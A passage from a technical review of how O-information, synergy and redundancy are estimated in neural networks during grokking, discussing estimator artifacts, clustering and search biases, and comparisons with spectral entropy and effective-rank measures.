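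The 2024 curves can therefore show only the synergy that appears in correlations between pairs of clusters. For example, two uncorrelated variables have this kind of synergy when each correlates with a third. A rise in the curve could mean either that the neurons became more synergistic or that existing synergy began to appear in these correlations.

Liardi and colleagues measured how much synergy is lost when a model includes only pairwise interactions. They generated random distributions with interactions between three or more variables, fitted a pairwise model to each and compared the O-information of the model with that of the original. For binary variables they used the Ising model, in which only pairs of variables influence each other directly. For continuous variables they used a normal distribution. With three, six and nine variables, the fitted models consistently had higher O-information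 than the originals, and the gap widened as variables were added.

A higher O-information can mean more redundancy or less synergy. To tell these apart, Liardi and colleagues also computed the S-information, which adds total correlation and dual total correlation instead of subtracting them and so reflects overall dependence. It was lower in the fitted models, which suggests that they had lost synergy. The models reproduced the original means and covariances to within 1% on average, so poor fitting was not the reason for the difference.

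All the data were synthetic, so the size of the loss in a real network is unknown. The copula method ranks the data first, which corrects for skewed individual variables. But it still describes the relations between variables only through pairwise correlations, so it should have the same loss.

### Neurons that output exactly zero

ReLU neurons cause a more practical problem because their output can be exactly zero most of the time, and the ranking step has no natural way to order identical values.

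When ranking values, some software orders ties by their position in the data. Suppose the inputs are in random order and two independent neurons are each zero on 90% of them. On the 81% of inputs where both are zero, their ranks rise together from the start of the data to the end. This alone gives the transformed neurons a correlation of about 0.58. Three such neurons have an estimated O-information of about +0.19 bits, even though they are independent.

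If several neurons are zero on every input, this method gives them identical ranks, so they look like perfect copies of one another. The determinant is then zero, and the formula has no finite value. These neurons should contribute nothing, because a constant has no entropy. Strong weight decay can produce such neurons, so the artifact could grow during the period researchers want to study.

Breaking ties at random prevents false dependence but hides some real dependence. For example, two identical neurons that are zero on 90% of inputs would have a correlation of about 0.36 instead of 1. Giving all the zeros their average rank avoids both errors in these examples, but the transformed variable has a large spike at one value, so it is far from normal.

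Combining neurons into clusters, as Clauw and colleagues did, may leave fewer exact zeros, depending on how one combines them. To check whether ties create false redundancy, one can shuffle each neuron's activations across inputs and repeat the whole calculation. Any redundancy that ties create will also appear in the shuffled data.

### Nearest neighbors

The nearest-neighbor method from the tensor network study estimates how dense the data are from the distances between points, so it doesn't need to sort the data into bins or assume a normal distribution. It can work reasonably well when there are only three output scores, as in that study.

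Nearest-neighbor estimators work much less well for larger groups of neurons because even the nearest points are far away. If 9,409 points are spread evenly over a square, a smaller square that holds four of them spans about 2% of each variable's range. In ten dimensions, a cube that holds four points spans 46%, so the estimate averages over almost half of each variable's range. Butakov and colleagues cite recent studies in which these estimators fail badly on high-dimensional data and on strongly dependent variables. Sakamoto and Sato got some negative estimates even in four dimensions. Having many activations that are exactly zero also causes trouble, because it can make points identical, and the distance between identical points is zero.

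Researchers still use nearest-neighbor estimation for small groups. *A Generative Model for Higher-Order Network Dynamics* (2026) uses it to estimate the S-information and O-information of sets of nodes, then scores the sets from those estimates. A set scores high when its S-information is unusually high and its O-information unusually low compared with a reference that has only pairwise interactions. This comparison is stricter than one with independent variables because the reference already includes pairwise dependence.

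### Learned estimators

A neural network can also learn the shape of the distribution. One well-known method, MINE, trains a network to give high scores to real pairs of values and low scores to pairs made by shuffling. The stronger the dependence, the better the network can tell real pairs from shuffled ones. *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) extends this to the total correlation of several variables. The result is a lower bound, which is useful for maximizing total correlation but not for finding the O-information. The O-information is a difference between two quantities, and the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low.

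Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi (2024), in *SΩI*, estimate the O-information by adding noise to the variables and training a network to remove it. The network learns to restore the original values in three situations:

- It receives noisy versions of all the variables.
- It receives only the noisy version of the variable it has to restore.
- It receives the noisy version of that variable and the exact values of all the others.

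If the variables are independent, the others are no help and all three guesses are the same. If they are dependent, the guesses differ. The total correlation is

C(X) = ∫ (1/4t²) E‖g_all − g_alone‖² dt

where t sets the amount of noise, g_all contains the guesses from the first situation and g_alone those from the second. Replacing g_alone with the guesses from the third situation gives the dual total correlation. The O-information is the difference, and a single network can learn all three tasks.

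Bounoua and colleagues tested the method on systems of six and ten variables with known O-information, using 100,000 samples to train the network and another 10,000 to compute the estimate. Some systems were redundant, some synergistic and some mixed, and each variable could have many dimensions. They compared the method with estimators that add up separately learned mutual informations. On redundant systems with few dimensions, all the methods were fairly accurate. On synergistic systems, the alternatives did poorly, while the new method stayed close to the true value. Its estimates became biased when synergy was very strong and the variables had been transformed to be non-normal.

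They also varied the amount of training data in a mixed system of ten variables. The estimates were very good with more than 10,000 samples, varied more at 10,000, and were more biased at 5,000. The full table for addition modulo 97 has 9,409 entries, and the 40% that Clauw and colleagues trained on has about 3,760. Experiments on grokking would therefore have sample sizes at or below the lower end of the range in which the method did well.

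The benchmarks do not test whether the learned method can find XOR-like synergy, which would be the main reason to prefer it over a Gaussian copula. All the systems were normally distributed, or were made non-normal only by stretching or squeezing each variable separately. That does not change the ranks of the values, so a Gaussian copula would be accurate on all of them.

Butakov and colleagues proposed a newer method that may need less data. It learns a flow that gradually moves samples from one distribution to another, for instance from shuffled pairs to real pairs. How much the flow expands or compresses space gives the change in entropy, and hence the mutual information. A similar flow with three endpoints gives the O-information.

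They tested the O-information version with only 1,000 training samples, on 20 random normal distributions for each number of variables:

| Variables | Average size of the true O-information | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 1.35 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 2.47 | 0.45 |

The errors are between 7% and 18% of the average true size. This is encouraging for small tasks, but these distributions were again all normal, so the test doesn't show how accurate the estimates would be for XOR. Butakov and colleagues also say that their approach still needs a fair amount of data and computing power.

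Grokking studies repeat the measurement many times, so the amount of computation per estimate matters. Training a separate network for each of the 968 groups of clusters at each of 100 checkpoints would take 96,800 training runs for each run of the original network. Learned estimators are more realistic for a few groups chosen in advance.

### When there is no true value to estimate

A better estimator helps only if the quantity being estimated has a definite value. The mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers often has no useful value. Because the network is deterministic, this information equals the entropy of the layer's activations, H(T), as in de Mello Koch and Ghosh's calculation.

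With a finite set of inputs, H(T) depends only on which inputs produce identical activations. If all 9,409 pairs in the addition task produce different activations, the information is log₂ 9,409, or 13.2 bits. If each pair (a, b) shares its activations only with (b, a), the information is 12.2 bits. Either value stays the same throughout training unless inputs that previously produced different activations begin to produce exactly the same ones. Relabeling the values of a variable does not change mutual information, so moving activations closer together has no effect as long as they remain different.

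When inputs are continuous, the mutual information between inputs and activations is usually infinite. A real number has unlimited decimal places, so even one activation can determine a continuous input with unlimited precision.

To get a value that changes during training, researchers have to limit the precision of the activations, either by sorting them into bins or by adding noise. The value then depends on how much precision they allow. If a neuron's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, bins of width 0.1 give 3.3 bits and bins of width 0.01 give 6.6 bits, and neither value is more correct.

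Noise has a similar effect. For a normally distributed activation with standard deviation s and added noise with standard deviation σ, the information is

½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

When the noise is small, halving every activation lowers the estimated information by almost 1 bit per independent direction. In a layer with 50 such directions, the estimate falls by almost 50 bits, although the layer distinguishes the inputs exactly as it did before. Weight decay shrinks weights, so it can look like compression if the noise stays fixed. Sakamoto and Sato avoid this by rescaling the representation before they add noise.

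This helps explain the dispute over whether networks compress their inputs as they learn. For example, a neuron with the tanh activation function, which keeps outputs between −1 and 1, might output −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 for four equally common inputs. With four bins of width 0.5, the estimated information is 2 bits. If the weights then grow tenfold, tanh pushes the two negative outputs below −0.98 and the two positive ones above 0.98. Only the two outermost bins are occupied, so the estimate drops to 1 bit. The true information remains 2 bits because the four outputs still differ.

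ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs do not pile up in this way when weights grow. This fits Saxe and colleagues' finding that ReLU networks showed no compression. The drop in the tanh example reflects a real change in how the activations are arranged, since the outputs have gathered into two groups, but the activations still reveal as much about the input as before.

The same difficulty affects the O-information between neurons. If each of 250 neurons gives a different output for every one of the 9,409 inputs, each neuron alone identifies the input. With exact values, the neurons are then 250 copies of one variable, and the O-information is 248 × 13.2, or about 3,270 bits, the highest possible. A random network would give the same value as a trained one. For continuous variables, Bounoua and colleagues note that exact copies have infinite total correlation, so a learned estimator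 applied to noise-free activations may have no finite value to converge to. The copula estimate usually stays finite only because it discards everything except correlations.

Even the sign of the O-information can depend on the precision. Suppose three neurons each output roughly 0 or 1, and the rounded values form an XOR system, but each neuron's exact output differs slightly from one input to the next. With two bins, the O-information is about −1 bit. With bins narrow enough to separate all the inputs, each neuron identifies the input and the O-information is +13.2 bits. Anyone who bins activations or adds noise to test for a change of sign during grokking would have to check that the result holds over a range of bin widths or noise levels.

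## From hundreds of neurons to one number

Even with a perfect estimator, researchers would still have to decide which groups of neurons to measure and how to summarize the results. A hidden layer of 250 neurons has about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵ multiplets of three or more, far too many to check. The software from Belloli and colleagues processed roughly 51,000 multiplets a second in its 30-variable test. At that rate, a single checkpoint would take this long:

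| Neurons per multiplet | Number of multiplets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,573,000 | 50 seconds |
| 4 | 158,882,750 | 52 minutes |
| 5 | 7.8 billion | 43 hours |
| 6 | 319 billion | 72 days |

In their 2024 grokking study, Clauw and colleagues reduced the layer to 10 clusters. That leaves only 968 multiplets, the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets minus the empty set, the 10 single clusters and the 45 pairs.

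### What clustering does to a layer

Agglomerative clustering starts with every neuron as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, here until 10 are left. Clauw and colleagues used the default settings of the software library scikit-learn and obtained one value per cluster for each input. They do not explain how they combined the neurons in a cluster, but the library's default for grouping features is to average them. They acknowledge that clustering may miss some structure. Nobody has tested how it affects the synergy and redundancy curves of a grokking network, so the problems below are possibilities suggested by small examples.

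Merging similar neurons removes redundancy before the O-information is calculated. Suppose the layer contains 10 independent fair bits, and 25 neurons copy each one. Each set of copies has an O-information of 23 bits, so the whole layer has 230 bits. Clustering merges each set into one cluster, and the 10 clusters are independent, so all 968 multiplets have an O-information of zero. The redundancy curve therefore reflects only the overlap that remains between clusters. If neurons became near-copies of one another as the network generalized, the curve might not rise.

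Clustering can also create synergy. By default, the library measures similarity by the distance between two neurons' activations, which depends on how large the activations are. Suppose two strong neurons output independent fair bits as 0 or 10, and two weak neurons output the same two bits as 0 or 1. Every multiplet of these four neurons has an O-information of zero. The two weak neurons are the closest pair, although they carry different bits. Averaging them leaves three clusters: one bit, the other bit and half their sum. Any two of these clusters determine the third, and the O-information of all three is −0.5 bits. Weight decay changes the size of activations, so it could change the clusters and the synergy curve even if the neurons shared information as before.

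It is also unclear whether Clauw and colleagues repeated the clustering at every checkpoint. If they did, neurons could move between clusters, and synergy could rise just because the same neurons were regrouped. Keeping the same clusters throughout would avoid this, but neurons that are similar late in training may have little in common early on, which would make their average hard to interpret. Researchers could test how much the choice of clusters matters by fixing them at different checkpoints and varying their number. Evaluating all 1,048,365 multiplets of twenty clusters would take only about 20 seconds per checkpoint.

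### Keeping only the extremes

Clauw and colleagues kept only the lowest and highest values, which makes sampling error matter more because the lowest estimate is likely to be one with a negative error. If 968 independent estimates all had the same true value, the lowest would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations below that value, and the highest about 3.2 above it.

How much this matters depends on the clusters. For example, three normal variables with correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 have an O-information of −0.27 bits. With about 3,760 training pairs, the Gaussian estimate has a standard deviation of roughly 0.013 bits. Choosing the lowest of 968 such estimates would make the value about 0.04 bits too low. The real bias is probably smaller, because the multiplets share clusters and so have correlated errors.

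One can repeat the whole procedure, including the clustering, on shuffled activations to see how low an O-information the search finds by chance. With a Gaussian copula, the result should be very close to zero unless tied values distort the ranks. This is because chance correlations between shuffled neurons are only about 0.016, and the O-information of a triplet with such small correlations is roughly their product. But this test understates the bias when the clusters do depend on one another, as in the example above. In that case, it is better to choose the multiplet using half of the inputs and measure its O-information on the other half.

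Clauw and colleagues describe their search as including pairs of neurons, which always have an O-information of zero. If they kept the pairs, the lowest value would always be zero or less, and the highest would always be zero or more.

They also report that the most synergistic sub-network grows during the emergence phase, but its size is hard to interpret. If three of ten clusters form an XOR system and the other seven are independent, all 128 multiplets that contain the XOR system have an O-information of −1 bit, regardless of size. Tiny errors then determine which multiplet has the lowest value, so the apparent size could jump from 3 to 10 without any change in the network.

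Two of the researchers had already helped develop a procedure that deals with these problems. Marinazzo, Van Roozendaal and colleagues applied the O-information to psychological questionnaires in *An information-theoretic approach to hypergraph psychometrics* (2022). They recalculated each value on resampled data to get a confidence interval, and corrected for the number of multiplets they tested. They also discarded any multiplet whose interval overlapped with those of its subsets with one fewer variable, which would remove the padded XOR systems above. In a simulation with nine separate triplets, the procedure found the dependence within the triplets and nothing in larger groups.

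*Quantifying dynamical high-order interdependencies from the O-information* (2020) applies a related rule to recordings of neurons: it stops adding neurons to a synergistic group when the next addition is not statistically significant. The 2024 grokking study reports no such significance tests.

### Most random systems are synergistic

A negative value that passes these tests could still be ordinary, because random systems are often synergistic. Liardi and colleagues mapped all possible correlation matrices for three normally distributed variables and found that synergy dominates in about 63% of them.

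The signs of the correlations are part of the reason. If the product of the three correlations is negative, as it is for about 35% of all matrices, the O-information is always negative. If the product is positive, the O-information can have either sign. Three correlations of 0.4 give +0.06 bits, but changing one of them to −0.4 makes the product negative and gives −0.30 bits.

Synergy does not have a majority in every family of small systems. Among models of three binary variables with only pairwise couplings, 45% were synergy-dominated. But in the broader families that Liardi and colleagues studied, both binary and normal, the average O-information falls without limit as variables are added. Their formula for normal variables gives these averages:

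| Variables | Average O-information (nats) |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.39 |
| 4 | −1.00 |
| 8 | −4.7 |
| 10 | −7.1 |
| 250 | −597 |

Redundancy dominated in fewer than one in 1,000 of the random systems with eight variables, so the averages do not come from a few extreme cases.

A hidden layer still has no single reference value, because the average depends heavily on how strong the random correlations are. The figure of −7.1 nats for ten variables assumes correlations as strong as those that arise by chance in only ten samples of independent variables. For 20 samples, the general version of the formula gives −0.30 nats.

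Real systems also have structure that random ones lack. Liardi and colleagues proved that the O-information is never negative when the variables form a tree, in which each depends directly on at most one other. It is never positive when all but one of the variables are independent and the remaining one is a function of them, as in modular addition. A reliably negative value therefore means that the dependencies between the clusters do not form a tree, but it does not show that training produced the synergy or that the network uses it.

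### Comparing with the untrained network

The change in O-information during training arguably matters more than its sign. If a layer starts at −7 nats and later reaches −20, the synergy found in random systems does not explain the difference. The starting value can be far from zero, as it was for both classifiers in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking*.

This comparison can separate what a network learns from what it has at the start. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) tracked an image network over ten training runs. A difference in modularity between its redundant and synergistic connections was already present before training, so learning cannot have created it. During training, triplets provided increasingly more information about the label than their best pair did, measured relative to what pairs add.

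But a change from the starting value can also come from stronger or weaker dependence of the same kind. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, demonstrate this with two correlated sources and a target that equals their average plus noise. They changed only the amount of noise:

| Noise variance | Synergy (nats) | Redundancy (nats) | O-information (nats) |
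|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | −0.17 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.051 | +0.03 |

The O-information changes sign even though the target still depends on the sources in the same way. Dividing synergy and redundancy by the total information does not help, because they do not grow in proportion to it. The researchers instead generate many random systems with the same total information and report where the real system ranks among them. A similar comparison at each checkpoint of a grokking network would show whether its synergy had risen more than the change in total information explains.

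### Measuring small groups

Researchers who want to avoid clustering can measure small groups of individual neurons. According to *Higher-Order Interactions in Brain Connectomics* (2025), neuroscientists typically compute the O-information of a vast number of triplets or quadruplets of brain regions and study the distribution of the values. Computing it for all triplets in a 250-neuron layer would take under a minute per checkpoint (see the first table).

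Looking only at triplets misses any dependence that appears only in larger groups. For example, if four bits always have an even sum, any three of them are independent. Averaging the triplets loses more information, because redundant and synergistic triplets cancel out. It also dilutes rare effects. A single XOR system among otherwise independent neurons would lower the average over 2,573,000 triplets by less than a millionth of a bit, though it would still stand out in the full distribution.

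Building larger groups by adding one neuron at a time, as Clauw and colleagues did in 2022, works better for finding redundancy than synergy. Adding another copy to a group of copies increases the redundancy immediately, but eight bits whose sum is always even show no dependence until all eight are in the group. In a 100-variable simulation, Belloli and colleagues needed about 20 repeats of such a search to find the most redundant groups and about 100 times as many to find the most synergistic ones. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse group to avoid getting stuck, needed far fewer repeats.

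In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) reduced each attention head's output to its overall size. They then applied partial information decomposition to pairs of heads, with the pair's own activity at the next word as the target. They averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its partners, ranked the heads on both, and subtracted one rank from the other.

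As Riedl and Rosas point out, this shows only the synergy between pairs of heads. Ranking also removes the overall level of synergy, so the ranks would stay the same if synergy doubled between every pair. The method can show synergy becoming concentrated in the middle layers during training, but not whether the network as a whole becomes more synergistic.

Choosing neurons in advance can miss synergy. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* sampled up to 1,500 triplets from the 24 most task-relevant channels in each layer, where a channel is the output of one filter. Selecting channels by their individual information about the label would exclude an XOR system, in which no channel is informative alone. The study's triplet measure, the information a triplet provides beyond its best pair, can also be positive without synergy. If the target consists of three independent bits and each channel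 carries a different one, the triplet provides one bit more than any pair, with no synergy.

### Random subsets and measures of the whole layer

Random selection avoids choosing neurons by their individual relevance, but the result is hard to generalize to the whole layer. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) used partial information decomposition to calculate how many neurons one must observe together, on average, to get a piece of information about the label. A value of 1 means single neurons are enough. They computed the full decomposition for layers of five neurons in networks trained on handwritten digits, and found that the average fell during training.

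For a layer of ten neurons, Ehrlich and colleagues picked five at random, with 26 different selections in each of 20 training runs. The number fell again, but the values varied widely. They consider this method unsuitable because its result is neither a lower nor an upper limit for the whole layer. It misses information that requires more than five neurons, and it can make information look synergistic when a single neuron outside the selection provides it.

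They got a firmer result by combining the ten neurons into five pairs and treating each pair's two values as one joint variable. They proved that, for groups of d neurons, the layer's true value lies between the grouped value and d times that value. If pairs give a value of 1.2, the true value is between 1.2 and 2.4. The proof requires keeping every neuron's value, so it does not apply to clusters that average them. The bounds also become very loose for large layers. If 250 neurons were divided into five groups, the upper bound would be fifty times the lower one, and the joint variables would have far too many possible values to estimate reliably.

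Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, avoid both selection and grouping. For neurons X₁, …, Xₙ and a target Y, they define the average degree of redundancy as

r̄ = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Y) / I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y)

It measures how many neurons can each provide a typical piece of information about the target on their own. The value is 3 for three copies of the target and 0 for three bits whose XOR is the target. A companion measure, the average degree of vulnerability, counts how many neurons are essential for a typical piece of information, so it is 0 for the copies and 3 for the XOR system. The number of terms grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, and the researchers applied the measures to layers with up to 2,048 units. In a network trained on handwritten digits, they found that removing neurons with high vulnerability tended to reduce accuracy more.

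Very different arrangements of neurons can get the same values. For example, both measures are zero if any two of three neurons reveal the target but no single one does.

These measures may also be uninformative for a wide layer in a grokking network. If the 250 neurons together distinguish all the input pairs at every checkpoint, they always contain the full 6.6 bits about the answer to addition modulo 97. The denominator of r̄ is then constant, so r̄ depends only on the information in individual neurons, not on how they combine. If every set of 249 neurons also distinguishes all the pairs, vulnerability is zero throughout training. Gutknecht and colleagues found that vulnerability stayed near zero throughout training in every layer of an image-compressing network with at least 128 units per layer.

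## Whether the measures add anything to simpler geometric statistics

A sceptic could accept every published synergy curve and still think information theory is unnecessary. Networks that generalize often come to use fewer dimensions, and the eigenvalues of a single matrix are enough to measure this. The calculation requires no clustering or search through hundreds of multiplets, and its result is easy to interpret, such as "this layer uses about 19 of its 128 dimensions". If the O-information only rises and falls with this count, it measures the same change but takes longer to compute and is harder to interpret.

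Studies from 2026 make this objection harder to dismiss. They measured such counts in grokking networks, using more seeds than the five in the 2024 O-information study, and also in networks that never grok.

### Spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 97 on 20% of the table. Every 200 steps they ran the same 512 training pairs through it and recorded the activations just before the output layer. They computed the covariance matrix of these d = 128 activations and divided each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them to get shares pₖ. The normalized spectral entropy is

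H̃ = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln d

H̃ is 1 if the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one. Raising d to the power H̃ gives an effective number of directions.

Over 10 seeds, spectral entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at the grokking step, defined here as the first step with 99% test accuracy. That is a drop from about 44 directions to 19, and the number then fell slowly to about 16.

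Truong and colleagues report that spectral entropy drops below a threshold of 0.609 before test accuracy rises in all 10 runs, by 1,020 steps on average. This claim combines two different measurements. The threshold is the average entropy at the grokking step, so some runs must still be above it then unless all have the same value. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five seeds, the values at the grokking step were 0.607, 0.617, 0.555, 0.654 and 0.621, so three of the five runs were still above 0.609.

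The 1,020-step figure comes from a separate rule that flags a drop of more than 0.05 within five measurements. This rule flagged a drop before grokking in only 5 of 10 runs on a second task (combining permutations).

Spectral entropy can also fall without generalization. In a plain feedforward network trained to add modulo 41, it dropped from 0.76 to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

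There is better evidence that simpler geometric statistics are easier to interpret. Truong and colleagues measured how closely the main directions of the activations followed sine and cosine waves of the answer. In the five repeated runs, this alignment rose from about 0.12 to 0.62 as spectral entropy fell, although any two quantities that drift steadily would be correlated. But in the feedforward network that never generalized, a similar measure of alignment stayed near 0.05. Falling entropy therefore shows that a network's activations are concentrating in a few directions, but not whether those directions are useful. The O-information between neurons has the same limitation, because it is calculated without the correct answer.

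### Effective rank before and after the jump

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, measured the weights instead of the activations. They used the effective rank of a weight matrix W,

ER(W) = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

where the sᵢ are its singular values divided by their sum. A matrix with k equal singular values and no others has an effective rank of k.

Their first network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and learned to add modulo 97. The effective rank of its first-layer weights rose slightly, from 114.6 at the start to 115.9 at step 12,500, when the network was beginning to generalize, just before the average grokking step. The rank began to fall around step 19,000 and reached 104 by step 100,000. In all 45 runs, which covered three tasks, the fall began after grokking.

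The late fall in effective rank also depended more on the optimizer than on generalization. When Mehendale and Chopra continued some runs from step 20,000 with a setting that made late updates much smaller, effective rank rose to about 118 instead of falling.

Their transformer behaved differently. It had fitted its training data by step 250 in every run, but test accuracy reached 95% anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the weights leading into its ReLU layer fell twice:

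- By step 4,000 it had dropped to about 60% of its initial value, because weight decay had removed most of the random starting weights. This happened whether or not the network later grokked.
- A second fall began about 1,900 steps before the grokking step, when test accuracy was already around 34%. It was steepest about 900 steps after the grokking step.

After step 4,000, effective rank fell by about 60% in the 29 runs that grokked and by 15–23% in the seven that only memorized. It fell in both groups, but the size of the fall distinguishes them.

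Mehendale and Chopra also counted how many directions of each weight matrix the transformer needed to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. Depending on the matrix, it needed 27 to 53 directions 3,000 steps before the grokking step, and 11 to 17 at the grokking step. For three of the four matrices, the count had fallen halfway by 740 to 960 steps before the grokking step. Excluded loss, the measure from Nanda and colleagues that rises as memorized answers disappear, had risen halfway at about the same time, so this simple count follows a known part of the mechanism in the same runs. A similar check on the synergy curves would make them much easier to interpret.

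Counting the directions a network needs to stay accurate can be misleading. In the feedforward network, the number of directions needed to keep 99% of test accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 after grokking, but the number needed to preserve the outputs stayed at 122. The network had become more confident, so its answers stayed the same despite larger errors in its outputs.

### When a reading at the grokking step misleads

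*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) examined whether effective rank measured at the grokking step can be treated as a property of the final network. Truong, who also worked on the spectral entropy study, trained feedforward networks with the overall size of their weights fixed at different levels. At two neighboring levels, the effective rank of the embedding (the weights that encode each input number) was about 46 and 48 at the grokking step. After much longer training, it was 42 in the first network and 12 in the second. The first network had only partly generalized, but the early measurements were too similar to show the difference.

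In the feedforward networks that generalized fully, the reading at the grokking step was 3 to 5 times the final value. In transformers, it was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value. Participation ratio and stable rank, two other ways to count directions, had the same problem.

The delay depended partly on the architecture. In a transformer without layer normalization, which rescales the activations for each input, 87% of the compression was complete by the grokking step. Adding layer normalization alone reduced this to 25%. The O-information may also keep changing long after grokking, so comparing its values across networks at their grokking steps could be just as misleading.

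The simpler statistics do not agree on when the change occurs:

| Study and network | Quantity | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, transformer | Spectral entropy of activations | Falls during the plateau; sharp drop about 1,020 steps before 99% test accuracy |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | Effective rank of weights | Second fall starts about 1,900 steps before 95% test accuracy and is steepest about 900 steps after |
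| Mehendale and Chopra, feedforward | Effective rank of first-layer weights | Starts to fall about 6,400 steps after 95% test accuracy |
| Truong, feedforward | Effective rank of the embedding | Settles at least 10,000 steps after the grokking step |

Some of the disagreement comes from dating different events, such as the start of a fall, its steepest point or its end. The accuracy threshold matters too. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, test accuracy was already about 60% nearly 1,000 steps before it reached 95%. A drop in spectral entropy 1,020 steps before 99% accuracy could therefore happen in the middle of the rise in test accuracy.

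Activations can also change before the change is visible in the weights. Truong cites one study in which networks reached low-rank weights just as test loss fell, and another in which a measure of Fourier structure reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. There is therefore no single agreed curve that makes the O-information unnecessary.

### Explaining the delay

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, accept that the O-information identifies training phases that match the behavior of the training and test loss curves. They object that it is not part of a wider theory of why generalization happens late.

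They propose measuring the network's final linear layer, or readout, separately from everything before it, which produces the representation. To compute their main measure, the critical dimension, they group the representations of inputs by correct answer and project them onto randomly chosen directions. The critical dimension is the smallest number of directions at which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A lower value means the groups are easier to tell apart. They also train a new readout on the frozen representation and compare its accuracy with the network's own.

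On modular addition, permutations and parity, the representation improved gradually during the plateau, while the readout adapted to the training examples much faster. By this account, the network answers the training examples correctly before its representation is good enough for new ones. This explains more of the delay than a synergy curve does, but not why the representation improves so slowly. These measures also have an advantage over spectral entropy because they use the correct answers, so they can distinguish useful structure from other structure.

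Chou and colleagues also conclude that the well-known MNIST example of grokking is an artifact of its unusually large starting weights. These weights first make the representation worse, and the apparent late learning is partly recovery from that damage. Tan and Huang used a version of this setup to study information between layers, and Sakamoto and Sato used one to study within-class variance. The MNIST results in both papers may therefore describe something other than what happens in modular addition.

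The criticism of the O-information is only about how to interpret it. Chou and colleagues did not compute it, so their results do not show whether it provides any information that the geometric measures do not.

### How much the O-information repeats

With a Gaussian copula, much of the overlap is mathematical. Let R be the correlation matrix of n neurons after the copula has transformed their activations. Their joint entropy is ½ ln[(2πe)ⁿ |R|]. When we put this into the formula for the O-information, the factors of 2πe cancel, because (n − 2)n + n − n(n − 1) = 0. A single neuron has a determinant of 1, whose logarithm is zero. This leaves

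Ω = ½(n − 2) ln|R| − ½ Σⱼ ln|R₋ⱼ|

where R₋ⱼ is the matrix without neuron j. By a standard identity, |R₋ⱼ| equals |R| divided by uⱼ, the share of neuron j's variance that the other neurons cannot predict linearly. Substituting this gives

Ω = −ln|R| + ½ Σⱼ ln uⱼ

The first term depends only on the eigenvalues, because the determinant is their product. This term is twice the total correlation, so the total correlation also depends only on the eigenvalues. Only the second term can add information about individual neurons.

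If all the correlations are weak, even the second term adds little. Expanding the logarithms gives

Ω ≈ Σ rᵢⱼ rⱼₖ rᵢₖ = (1/6) Σ (λᵢ − 1)³

where the first sum runs over all triplets of neurons and the second over the eigenvalues of R. For three neurons with correlations of 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The approximation gives 0.001 nats and the exact value is 0.0009.

*Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems* (2025) links the leading term of such an expansion to structural balance theory, which studies networks of friendly and hostile ties. It also proves that synergy dominates whenever the correlations are antibalanced. For three neurons, this means that the product of their correlations is negative.

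### Compression can imitate synergy

A fall in the number of directions can also change the sign of the O-information. Suppose n neurons are different linear mixtures of k independent factors, with k smaller than n, and each neuron has a little independent noise of variance s. As s approaches zero, |R| shrinks like s to the power n − k, and each |R₋ⱼ| like s to the power n − k − 1. The largest term in the O-information is then

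(n/2 − k) ln(1/s)

The term is negative with more than n/2 factors and positive with fewer. For 10 neurons with noise of variance 0.01, it is −18 nats with nine factors, zero with five and +18 nats with one. A layer that loses directions one at a time would therefore first become synergistic and then redundant.

Liardi and colleagues found the second half of this pattern in simulations. They described systems of 9 and 30 variables with factor models, which explain correlations through a few shared causes. As they reduced the number of factors, O-information rose, especially in the larger system. Total dependence fell, so they attribute the rise to lost synergy.

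Clauw and colleagues (2024) saw synergy rise and later fall while redundancy rose. Steady compression across their 10 clusters could produce this pattern, but that explanation is untested because they did not report how many directions the clusters used.

By the same calculation, if a layer already uses fewer than half as many directions as it has neurons, further compression should raise the O-information. The flip from positive to negative that Riedl and Rosas predict would then be hard to explain by compression alone, which makes their prediction more interesting.

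### Rank and pairwise correlations in the other measures

Information between layers overlaps with rank even more directly. Matrix entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank of the similarity matrix. If r₁ and r₂ are the effective ranks for two layers and r₁₂ is the effective rank of their entry-by-entry product, Tan and Huang's matrix mutual information is

ln(r₁ r₂ / r₁₂)

The order-2 version of matrix entropy, −ln Σ λᵢ², is the logarithm of the participation ratio, (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², because the eigenvalues sum to 1. The participation ratio gives less weight to small eigenvalues than the effective rank does. With eigenvalues of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the effective rank is 1.48 and the participation ratio is 1.23.

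The joint rank r₁₂ adds information because it depends on which inputs each layer represents similarly. But in Tan and Huang's experiments, the matrix entropy of the output alone also changed sharply at the jump, so there is no evidence yet that the joint term helps to identify grokking.

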